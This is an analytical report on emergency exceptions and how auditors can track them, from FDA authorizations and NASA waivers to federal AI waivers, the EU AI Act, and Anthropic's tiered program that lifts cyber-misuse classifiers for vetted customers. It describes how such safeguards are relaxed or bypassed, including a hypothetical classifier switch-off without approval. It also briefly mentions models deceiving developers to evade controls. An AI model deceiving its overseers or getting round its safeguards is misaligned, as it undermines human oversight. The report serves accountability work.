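FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19* explains that EUAs do not depend on the Covid-19 public health emergency, which the government let expire on May 11, 2023. That emergency was a separate declaration under a different law. Eight weeks before it expired, the health secretary amended the determination behind the EUAs so that it also covered a "significant potential" for an emergency.

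The HHS secretary found on June 29, 2026 that circumstances no longer justified the Covid-19 declarations. MyChesCo's *HHS Sets Timetable to End COVID Emergency Authorizations* describes the decision as another step away from pandemic-era powers. Authorizations for devices, including tests, end after 180 days, and those for drugs end after a year. Tests will have kept their emergency status for more than three and a half years after the public health emergency expired.

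FDA also kept issuing new emergency authorizations. Of the 74 antigen tests in FDA's *In Vitro Diagnostics EUAs*, 19 were first authorized after May 11, 2023, and 15 of those also detect flu. Tests that can distinguish COVID-19 from flu are useful, but the law allows emergency authorization only if there is no adequate, approved and available alternative. By August 2023, FDA had cleared at least one combined test through the ordinary route. That test was for laboratories, and the new ones include home tests, so FDA may well have been right each time. An auditor would still want to see how FDA considered existing alternatives in the later decisions.

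Ending all the authorizations in May 2023 would have taken away products that hospitals and families were using, and manufacturers needed time to run the studies that ordinary approval requires. Both are good reasons for a transition period, but they don't explain why it had no end date for three years.

The exception will also continue in part after December 26. If FDA accepted a manufacturer's application for ordinary approval before that date, the agency does not intend to object to continued sales while it reviews the application. FDA's list of EUAs will be shorter, but some of the same unapproved products will still be on the market under an informal policy. A count of open exceptions should include those products until FDA approves or rejects them.

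An exception can last for years when nobody has a reason to close it. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* still lists a July 2011 authorization to hand out the antibiotic doxycycline after an anthrax attack. According to the page, other legal arrangements from 2016 made the authorization unnecessary, and FDA "will" terminate it. It probably does no harm, but unneeded entries make it harder to check the list for exceptions that are still in use after the grounds for them have gone.

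FDA's 2017 authorization for an atropine injector, an antidote to nerve agents, is still in effect, even though FDA approved a 2 mg injector from the same manufacturer in July 2018. FDA may have good reasons for this, such as older stock that the approval doesn't cover, but the page gives none.

The bird flu tests are still authorized partly because the grounds for authorizing them have widened. The 2013 determination concerned the H7N9 virus. In July 2024 the secretary broadened it to all influenza A viruses with pandemic potential, and it still supports the old declaration. The secretary published this decision and gave reasons for it, so the change wasn't drift. But it is now hard to imagine the grounds disappearing, since some flu virus will always have pandemic potential.

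New exceptions can also cover uses that would not qualify on their own. In November 2026 Newsroom America carried a government announcement that FDA had given emergency authorization to a Roche test that detects syphilis, herpes and mpox from a single swab. The headline emphasized syphilis, but the legal basis is presumably the 2022 declaration on mpox tests. Testing one sore for all three infections makes medical sense, but a reviewer should check whether authorizations under that declaration are still mostly about mpox.

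### The FBI's exigent letters

The FDA at least decides whether to grant an emergency use authorization (EUA) before the product reaches patients under it. Between 2003 and 2006, by contrast, the FBI used exigent letters to get phone records first, promising that subpoenas would follow.

The inspector general's second investigation, *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of Exigent Letters and Other Informal Requests for Telephone Records* (2010), explains how this became normal. Phone company employees worked in the same office as the FBI unit, and agents asked them for records by e-mail, in person and on sticky notes. Staff used the same form letter for most requests, and many requests had nothing to do with an emergency. New employees learned the practice from colleagues who assumed that somebody had approved it.

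Federal law already allowed a phone company to hand over records voluntarily in an emergency, if it believed in good faith that there was a danger of death or serious injury. Agents requesting records this way had to describe the danger. With an exigent letter, they could leave out the description because the promised subpoena seemed to make it unnecessary.

In 2006, FBI officials tried to repair the record by signing 11 "blanket" national security letters to cover records the bureau had already obtained for almost 4,000 phone numbers. The inspector general found these letters improper. An auditor who checked only whether each phone number had a legal document attached would have seen a great improvement that year, although nobody had reviewed whether each request had been justified.

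A log should therefore record the time of the act and the time of the approval separately, in fields that nobody can edit later. It should also show how many acts each approval covers, because one signature for several hundred phone numbers suggests that the signer didn't look at each one.

### Breaking the glass

Hospitals restrict who can open a patient's electronic record, but a doctor treating an unconscious stranger can't wait for permission. Many systems therefore have an override that staff call "break the glass", after the pane over a fire alarm. The user states a reason, and the system opens the record and logs the access for later review.

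*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined a month of such log data from hospitals in central Norway. Staff had used the exception about 295,000 times. About 43% of users had used it, opening the records of 54% of the patients. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that this was too common to count as an exception.

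Most of these accesses were probably legitimate, made by staff who had found the quickest way to do their jobs. Patients move between wards, specialists give second opinions, and secretaries prepare appointments, often in ways the access rules did not anticipate.

As a result, nobody could use the log to catch snooping. If a reviewer spent two minutes on each entry, reviewing one month's entries would take about 9,800 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for five people. The reasons given were little help in choosing which entries to read, because many were too vague to check or were stock phrases that a nurse looking up a neighbor could also choose.

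Some of the reasons were informative, though, and Røstad and Edsberg used them to work out which access rules to change. If thousands of entries mention patients arriving from another department, the hospital could give the receiving department access automatically. The exception would then be rare enough to review. Changing the rule is also the remedy for a drug alert that fires too often, and hospitals should probably try it before they discipline anyone. As with any rule change, the hospital should record the date of the change in the log.

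### NASA's waivers

The space shuttle flew with thousands of written exceptions. NASA kept a list of critical items, and failure of the most serious ones could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. If engineers could not redesign or replace such a part to meet the requirements, managers could grant a waiver and fly anyway.

After the shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing seven astronauts, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted these waivers. Its *Report* (2003) lists 4,222 items in the most critical categories, of which 3,233 (77%) had waivers. More than 36% of the waivers, or about 1,160, had not been reviewed in ten years. Each of these allowed the shuttle to fly with a potentially fatal weakness, based on analysis at least a decade old.

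The large number of waivers may be reasonable, because some parts of a spacecraft can't have a backup. The shuttle has only one wing on each side, for example, so a wing may need a waiver. The ten-year figure is harder to excuse, because NASA could have looked at every waiver once a decade by reviewing about 323 a year, or six a week.

In the Columbia accident, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the shuttle's wing. The waiver list should not be blamed for this. NASA's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris, but foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. As the shuttles kept coming home, engineers gradually came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. After a large piece struck a booster in October 2002, managers asked for an explanation, but the deadline slipped until after Columbia's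 flight.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan had named this process "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the loss of another shuttle in 1986. People in an organization come to accept a departure from their own safety standards as normal, usually because nothing bad has happened so far. In Challenger's case, the departure was damage to the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Engineers found the damage after early flights, analyzed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The next time, somewhat worse damage looked like a small step from what they had already accepted.

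In 1985 NASA formally restricted launches because of the O-rings, and a manager then waived the restriction for every later flight, including Challenger's last. Vaughan found that the waivers followed NASA's procedures, with the required analysis and signatures, although many people later saw them as rule-breaking. If that is right, auditors checking the paperwork would have passed them all. To catch the problem, a reviewer would have had to compare the waivers and check whether NASA was accepting more damage over time.

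Critics think this account excuses managers too easily. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer recommended against flying in such cold weather. NASA officials pushed back, and the company's managers overruled their own engineers. Charles Perrow, also a sociologist, argued in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan had used culture to explain what was really an exercise of power. On this view, managers with a schedule to keep overrode engineers who knew better, and the risk had not become normal to everyone.

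Vaughan's defenders can reply that the same engineers had accepted the damage for years, and that by the last night they lacked the data to persuade anyone. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a long habit of acceptance makes a late objection look unreasonable and so easier for a manager under pressure to dismiss. A log would need to record the size of each accepted deviation to show normalization, and who objected and who overruled them to show the use of power.

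Hindsight is also a problem, because Vaughan chose a case that ended in disaster. Organizations accept many deviations that never hurt anyone, and some of the rules involved were too strict to begin with. A long series of waivers is therefore a good reason to re-examine the evidence, but it doesn't show that the next flight will fail.

### Four measures

Auditors can use four numbers from a log to check whether an emergency exception was later approved and whether it ended. To determine whether the emergency was real, they have to review the file, considering only what people knew at the time.

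| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Delay before approval | Time from the emergency act to the decision on it |
| Share never approved | Emergency acts past the deadline without approval, divided by all emergency acts past the deadline |
| Share renewed | Exceptions renewed at their end date, divided by all exceptions that reached an end date |
| Age of open exceptions | Time since the grant, and separately time since the last real review |

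The delay is only meaningful when compared with a deadline, such as the 24 hours that EU law gives police to request authorization after starting an urgent biometric search. An average delay can also make the process look better than it is. Suppose staff override a safeguard 100 times in emergencies, and each override needs approval within three days. Supervisors approve 80 in time, usually within a day, and refuse five. Nobody follows up on the other 15. The average delay for approved cases is one day, but that leaves out the 15 cases with no decision, because they have no delay to measure.

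The share of cases never approved is 20%. If a manager discovers the gap on day 40 and signs one form approving all 15 cases, that share falls to 5% and the median delay hardly changes. The FBI's blanket letters would have had the same effect on its figures. The log's owner should therefore also publish the share approved within the deadline, which stays at 80% whatever anyone signs later. Refusals should appear separately from cases that nobody ever decided.

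A high renewal rate may be fine if the grounds for the exceptions persist. It is more worrying when renewal is nearly automatic, as with delayed-notice search warrants, which judges hardly ever refuse to extend. It is therefore useful to count how many renewals cite new evidence. Many emergency use authorizations (EUAs) have no renewal rate because they have no fixed end date. A table should list these as "no end date" rather than 0%, which would wrongly suggest that they all ended on time.

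Covid-19 antibody tests show how old emergency authorizations can get. Half of the 71 tests on FDA's August 2026 list were first authorized on or before September 29, 2020, so the median authorization will be more than six years old when the declarations end in December. The list shows an individual update since the end of 2022 for only one of the tests. FDA may have reviewed others without changing anything, but the list has no "last reviewed" date, which would take almost no effort to add.

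Averages and percentages can also mislead here, because new exceptions dilute the old ones. If NASA had granted another 3,233 waivers in 2003, the share not reviewed in ten years would have dropped from 36% to 18% without anyone reviewing an old waiver. Granting new waivers can't lower the number of exceptions past a fixed age, which was about 1,160 at NASA.

A list of open exceptions also overstates how long a typical one lasts, because the short ones have already closed. FDA's emergency authorization for hydroxychloroquine lasted 79 days, while the one for doxycycline has been open for 15 years. To estimate a typical length, an auditor should track every exception granted in a given year until it closes.

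## Exceptions written into AI law and government policy

NASA could count its waivers because it kept them on one list. The US government's rules for its own use of AI also allow waivers, and they require a yearly check that NASA's waivers lacked. Agencies have hardly used these waivers, and the same rules include easier ways to avoid the requirements that leave less of a record.

### The waiver in M-25-21

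The rules are in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21. OMB is the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. For each such use, an agency must:

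1. Test the system before deployment.
2. Write an impact assessment and have someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system review it.
3. Monitor the system for harmful effects.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Keep it under human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give affected people a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback.

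Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document these practices or stop using the system.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices for a specific system. The officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its context, that following the practice would on balance leave people less safe or their rights less protected, or that it would be "an unacceptable impediment" to the agency's critical work. The first ground might cover a tool that already prevents harm, if the agency would have to switch it off for months of testing. The second is looser because the memorandum doesn't define "critical" or "unacceptable".

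The officer can't delegate the decision and must certify every year that each waiver is still valid. The officer must also keep a central record of waivers and report each grant or revocation to OMB within 30 days, with the supporting evidence. The agency then publishes a summary of each waiver with its justification, or states that it has no waivers.

On paper, this is one of the better exception procedures in government. Its main weakness is that nobody outside the agency has to approve a waiver, and the officer who grants it must also promote AI there.

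OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies withhold some AI uses from the public, but they must still publish how many withheld uses have a waiver and how many requirements each waiver covers. The Defense Department doesn't have to publish an inventory of its AI uses, but it must report waivers. Intelligence agencies are exempt from both duties, and the memorandum doesn't cover national security systems at all.

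### What happened at the deadline

In 2025 agencies published plans for complying with the memorandum. Most of the 20 plans available that autumn described a procedure for waivers, but no agency stated in its plan that it had approved one, according to *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025), from the federal technology news site FedScoop. When the risk management deadline came, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress and reported their answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

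FedScoop named one waiver in use. It waives the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The Department of Energy lists the tool as not high-impact, so the tool didn't need a waiver.

Elsewhere, agencies changed the status of their systems:

- The Department of Energy relabeled two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, from high-impact to not high-impact.
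- The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same with an AI records management system. Its one remaining high-impact use in operation had not yet met all the requirements.
- The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on its practices for 90 high-impact uses in operation, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies. It retired four others or moved them back to the stage before deployment.

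The Veterans Affairs changes are what the memorandum demands of a system that isn't ready, provided that staff really stopped using it.

Other agencies continued their high-impact AI uses despite gaps in safeguards or reporting. NASA told FedScoop that its single high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department's inventory had no information on an appeal process for either of its two high-impact uses. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update.

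If these systems were running without a required practice, their agencies were violating the rules, since nobody had granted an exception. The agencies should have stopped using the systems or applied for a waiver, which would at least have put the reason on record. The near-empty waiver log is therefore poor evidence that agencies were following the rules.

### Correction or exit?

M-25-21 lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as facial recognition by police, medical diagnosis and hiring. An agency can still determine that a particular use doesn't fit the definition, and the seven practices then no longer apply. This is much easier than getting a waiver:

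| Way out of the practices | Who decides | What the agency must show | What the public should see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Chief AI officer, in person | A written risk assessment, with a new certification every year | A summary of each waiver |
| Determination that the use is not high-impact | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer | Written documentation that the use doesn't meet the definition | A summary of each determination |
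| Pilot | Chief AI officer | Limited scale and duration | The word "pilot" in the inventory |
| Retirement | The agency | That it no longer uses the system | An entry in the next inventory |

The public summary of determinations has weakened in practice. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), written under President Biden, told agencies to recertify all their active determinations and publish the list. The 2025 instructions set a form and a deadline for waivers but none for determinations, although M-25-21 still requires agencies to publish both. The public record of determinations is now mostly a label in the inventory, "presumed high-impact but determined not", sometimes with a sentence or two of explanation.

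The 2025 inventories list 110 of about 3,600 AI uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Another 445 are listed as high-impact. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), a compilation of the data, notes that a search for "high-impact" will count both groups together. In January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had 51 active uses labeled high-impact and 46 presumed high-impact but determined not to be.

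The share of uses under the stricter rules fell from about 16% in 2024 to 12% in 2025. Much of this fall came from NASA listing more uses, rather than from mass reclassification. NASA went from 18 listed uses to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects, and only one of the 425 is high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share is about 14%. The number of uses under the stricter rules rose from roughly 340 to 445.

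There is a good case that many relabeled systems never belonged in the category. Copilot for Microsoft 365 mostly helps office workers write and summarize, and OMB's guidance treats drafting documents and summarizing reports as routine. The chief information officer of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets government hiring policy, called agencies "overly cautious" for assuming that any AI in hiring was high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

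The case for suspicion rests mainly on how DHS updated its AI inventory in July 2026, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes how Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity app for travelers without giving a reason and erased what it had reported about managing the app's risks. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a license plate reader back to a pilot, though it had been in operation since September 2025, and deleted the fields on safeguards, which had all read "in-progress". Pilots are exempt from the practices only if they are limited in scale and duration, and ICE didn't explain what had changed.

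The same update contains better examples. DHS gave a reason for downgrading a visa database, describing it as an advanced search tool, and it upgraded an airport screening tool to high-impact. *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) nevertheless concludes that DHS and ICE failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards.

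The Department of Health and Human Services had four AI uses under stricter rules in 2024 and listed none of them as high-impact in 2025. One was a tool that sorted reports about the safety of children released from federal care and recommended which to handle first. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* found a very similar entry in the new inventory that no longer mentions setting priorities. The inventory doesn't show whether the department removed that function or only the mention of it. The downgrade may be right if the function is gone, but otherwise children may be waiting longer because of a ranking that nobody has to test.

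The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact AI uses by April, and in September its inspector general told it to improve how it classifies them, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

The Energy Department's change looks like a correction, but the border agency's can't be judged because the agency removed the evidence. An auditor who read only the waiver log would see one harmless tool at Los Alamos and none of the 110 determinations, though it would be unfair to treat all of those as evasions.

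A log of status changes would fix most of this. Each entry needs the date, the old and new labels, the reason, the official responsible and whether the software or its use changed. The old risk information should stay in the file. Chief AI officers already have to track determinations centrally, so the extra work would be small.

### When a person makes the decision

Most downgrades rely on the phrase "a principal basis". Agencies argue that a person makes the decision and the AI only supports them. For example, DHS determined that ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps ICE find people, is not high-impact because its output is limited to standardized address data.

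M-25-21 allows this argument but also states that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". Under OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), an AI summary is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official reads the application and justifies the decision from it. If officials merely approve the AI's output, the use is still high-impact.

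Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that a tool can have a large effect on an outcome without being subject to the practices. This seems right, because an official who reads the whole file after seeing a tool's recommendation to reject may still lean toward rejecting.

OPM's test is sensible, but it depends on behavior that can change after the agency has chosen the label. Busy hiring officials could learn to accept summaries without checking them, just as hospital staff learn to click through alerts. The use would then be high-impact, but the inventory would still show the old label. To catch this drift, a reviewer would have to check a sample of decisions for signs that officials had opened the applications and sometimes disagreed with the AI.

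### Autonomous weapons

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) still referred agencies to M-25-21 in December 2025. M-25-21 leaves weapons to the Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

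The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. This at least leaves the decision to one very senior official, but a weapon needed urgently is also likely to have had the least testing.

Some weapons don't need the senior review, including semi-autonomous ones and certain defensive systems that operators supervise. A program office that can describe its weapon as one of these doesn't need a waiver, so a count of waivers would miss any weapon wrongly classified as exempt.

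The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 requires yearly reports to Congress, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any waivers. Members of Congress can therefore compare the number of waivers with the number of approvals. The public generally can't, because the reports go to the congressional defense committees. These rules may change, as a Senate committee has approved new provisions on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

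### Live facial recognition under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains an exception procedure much closer to wiretap law. Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 has banned police from using live biometric identification in public places, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list. The Act allows three purposes:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
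- preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A country must first pass its own law to permit any of these. If a country reports no uses, its police may have shown restraint or may have no legal power to use the technology.

Police need advance authorization from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In an urgent case they may start without it but must apply within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. No such rule applied to the FBI's exigent letters, and agents could keep the records even when the promised subpoena never came.

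Police must also notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use. Each year these regulators send the European Commission the number of authorization decisions and their results, and the Commission publishes the combined figures in a report. An auditor could compare the courts' decisions with the police notifications. A use that appears in the notifications but not in the courts' records would be an urgent search for which nobody sought approval.

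However, the required figures do not show how many people each authorization affects. One authorization could cover a camera at a quiet border post or at a railway station that 100,000 people pass through in a day. American wiretap reports include the number of people intercepted, and the Commission could ask for the numbers of faces scanned and false matches.

Article 46 contains a separate exception for high-risk AI systems. These systems normally have to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before anyone sells or uses them. A national authority can allow a system to be used before the assessment is complete for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The permission lasts for a limited period, and the authority must inform the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. In an emergency,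 police and civil protection services can start using a system without permission and apply for it during or after use. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system and discard the results.

That resembles an emergency authorization from the FDA, except that the national authority must conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. The exception is therefore meant to postpone the assessment without lowering the standard. The authority may find it hard to judge compliance before the assessment that is supposed to test it.

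The exception has little practical effect until the requirements for high-risk systems apply. Most of them were originally due to apply on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and policing, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### When a developer departs from its own safety rules

The laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, mostly require each company to write its own safety framework. A company that makes an exception is therefore departing from rules that it wrote itself and can change.

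California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also prohibits materially false statements about compliance and protects employees who report violations. A formal loosening of the rules therefore becomes public, but a single decision to ignore them may not, because the law doesn't require companies to report each departure.

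Companies must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. These include physical harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries or deaths after someone steals a model or the company loses control of it, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. If an employee turns off a biological-weapons classifier for a customer without the approval that the company's framework requires, and the customer does nothing harmful with the access, the company has broken its framework but has no incident to report. A log of incidents would therefore contain only the departures that went badly wrong.

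A company can also approve thousands of overrides without departing from its framework if the framework permits reduced safeguards for vetted customers, as in the developers' verification programs.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish frameworks, and it shortens the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents to 72 hours. Faster reports will help officials respond to emergencies, but they still won't cover exceptions that cause no harm.

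The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to exception reporting. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess their frameworks at least once a year, covering any departures from them, even those that did no damage, and the reasons. But signing is voluntary, companies identify their own departures, and the code doesn't require them to publish the assessments. Self-reporting can miss a lot, as it did with the national security letters.

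Outside checks are being introduced slowly. The EU code calls for independent evaluators in many cases, but they test models rather than check whether staff followed the rules. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028.

A voluntary agreement may bring auditors in sooner. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. If those standards don't require a record of exceptions, an auditor could confirm that a company has an approval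 procedure without learning how often staff bypass it.

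## Reduced safeguards for approved customers of frontier models

The laws and agreements on frontier AI mostly let each developer choose which customers get reduced safeguards. At first, developers did this by hand. In 2025 Anthropic gave some users access to models whose output was not restricted by its new weapons classifiers. Staff first checked whether the user's organization was legitimate and complied with company policy, and how well it protected its information. Anthropic now has an application portal, access tiers and limits on the number of users. The most detailed published rules are those of its Cyber Verification Program, which approved Helton in April 2026.

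### Four categories of cyber use

A grant only matters for requests that the classifiers would otherwise block. For Fable 5, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity work into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, self-spreading malware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block it until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
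| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, incident response, taking malware apart | Allow it, apart from false positives |

The first two categories, prohibited use and high-risk dual use, differ in how much more attackers gain than defenders. Anthropic admits that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as hiding from security software, so the line between the categories is a judgment about likely harm. Exceptions were mostly for high-risk dual use. Under the program's earlier rules, customers could apply to have it unblocked, but the ordinary application did not cover prohibited use.

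The last category makes overrides harder to interpret. The program's lowest tier unlocks malware analysis and incident response, both of which Anthropic lists as benign. AppSec Santa needed a grant to get help analyzing a worm. Anthropic published these categories later and for a different model, but under them, that grant corrected a false positive. If many overrides in the lowest tier are like this, their number mainly measures classifier errors.

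### Three tiers

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced the current tiers on October 6. They combine two older programs. Project Glasswing gave organizations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's strongest models for hacking. The original Cyber Verification Program reduced the safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models. The current rules from Anthropic set these terms:

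| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a vulnerability is real | Authorized penetration testing, development of exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
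| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |
| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic with the US government |

Every tier still bans extortion, election interference, physical damage, denial-of-service attacks, destroying data or devices on a large scale, and any request that states a malicious purpose. Fintable's approval e-mail, sent a month earlier, also kept the blocks on mass data theft and on control servers for hijacked machines. Anthropic's new list mentions neither. Anthropic may have decided to allow control servers in the higher tiers, since red teams often need one to imitate a real intruder. The list may also be incomplete, since it follows the word "including". An auditor who found an override for a control server would need to know which explanation is right.

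The limits apply only to the number of users, so 75 testers running AI agents could still produce any number of overrides. But the limits are well enforced on Anthropic's developer platform, where software counts the seats, including one for every administrator. If an organization exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the reduced safeguards until it is back under. Most of the program's other conditions depend more on customers being honest.

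### What applicants must prove

Applicants for Defense Access describe their security work. Individuals show a photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations give their legal name, address and registration number, and must attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys (the passwords programs use to reach the model) at least every seven days.

Red Team Access requires evidence of offensive security work. An established penetration testing firm must have one of the following in its own name: a testing accreditation, full membership in an international association of incident response teams, authority to issue entries in CVE, the public catalog of software flaws, or a recent CVE credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without any of these can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, advertises testing services, employs two certified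 testers and has recently completed a job. An in-house team must name its lead and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

Anthropic asks for links to sources it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. On paper this is much stricter than the vetting Helton described in April, and an auditor can check the links later. The rules are weaker on security at the customer. Red Team applicants attest that they do background checks and control their own devices, but the rules don't mention inspections.

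The CVE credit may also become easier to earn. Partners in Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report. Anyone can now use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws, so a firm could use this public model to earn the credit that helps it qualify for a less restricted one. If that becomes common, the requirement will weaken even though its wording stays the same. To notice the change, a reviewer would have to compare the evidence in this year's approvals with last year's.

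Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorized to test critical systems and list the work they can't do with Red Team Access. The list makes them explain why a smaller exception would not be enough, much as police must show that normal methods won't work before they get a wiretap. The US government then takes part in the review. The rules don't specify which agency is involved or who makes the decision if that agency and Anthropic disagree. If the government keeps its own list of approvals, an auditor could compare the two records of each grant, as with the reports that judges and prosecutors file on wiretaps.

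### Grants that widen after approval

Many organizations entered the top tier without going through this review. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access and do not need new approval for current models. CyberScoop reported roughly 50 initial partners and a later expansion by about 150 organizations in 15 countries. If all of them moved, up to 200 organizations would have the widest exception, or 5,000 people at 25 users each. The real number may be much lower, because at its launch Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations.

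Anthropic advises in its rules that most critical infrastructure organizations working on defense don't need Specialized Access. Glasswing's purpose was defensive, so some members probably have more access than they would get if they applied today. Members have used Mythos for months and may be in the middle of fixing serious flaws, so it is reasonable to avoid interrupting their work by giving them a transition period. After that, each member would have to show that it still needs the top tier.

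Grants also widen when Anthropic releases a new model, because every tier includes future models. A customer approved in October gained access to Mythos 5.2 in November without applying again. Anthropic announced this rule, so it isn't strictly drift, but no one has to ask whether a customer trusted with one model should also have a stronger one. Members of the original program moved to the new tiers. If AppSec Santa is still a member, its same-day approval from May may now cover a Mythos model.

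An approved organization can also add users without a new application, but in the two higher tiers new users must belong to the team it named in its application. On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access covers every user in the organization, including those who do no security work.

### Clients, refusals and withdrawals

By default, customers may use a grant only on their own code, products and infrastructure. A penetration testing firm therefore needs a second approval to use the model for clients, and a separate one for each service it offers. In a "managed service", the firm's staff operate the model and clients see only finished work that staff have reviewed. Anthropic aims to decide on managed service applications in about a week. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let clients prompt the model themselves. This caution makes sense, because Anthropic would not have vetted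 those clients. Anthropic can remove customers from the program for serving clients without approval.

In October, Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications for any client-facing products. The current rules accept applications for defensive products that clients can't direct, as long as data retention is on. The date of this change is unclear because the page with the current rules is marked "Updated October 6, 2026" but lists Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Covered Models* dates to November 9. Without dated versions of the rules, an auditor may not know which rules applied on the day of an override. The FDA, by contrast, puts a new date on each reissued emergency authorization.

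Under its October guidance, Anthropic may turn an organization down for several reasons, such as being unable to verify who the applicant is or worrying that someone could compel the applicant to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

A rejected applicant can try again after seven days. An organization that fails twice and then succeeds adds two refusals and one grant to the count, so the refusal rate per application could make the process look strict even if almost every applicant eventually got in. The surveillance court's figures had the same problem, because the results for draft and final applications were very different. Anthropic also gives applicants who qualify a lower tier while it reviews their request for a higher one. Anyone publishing a count would have to explain how it treats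 repeat applications and these lower-tier grants.

Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. The rules don't require regular renewal and, like Fintable's e-mail, contain no end date.

### OpenAI's program and access for biologists

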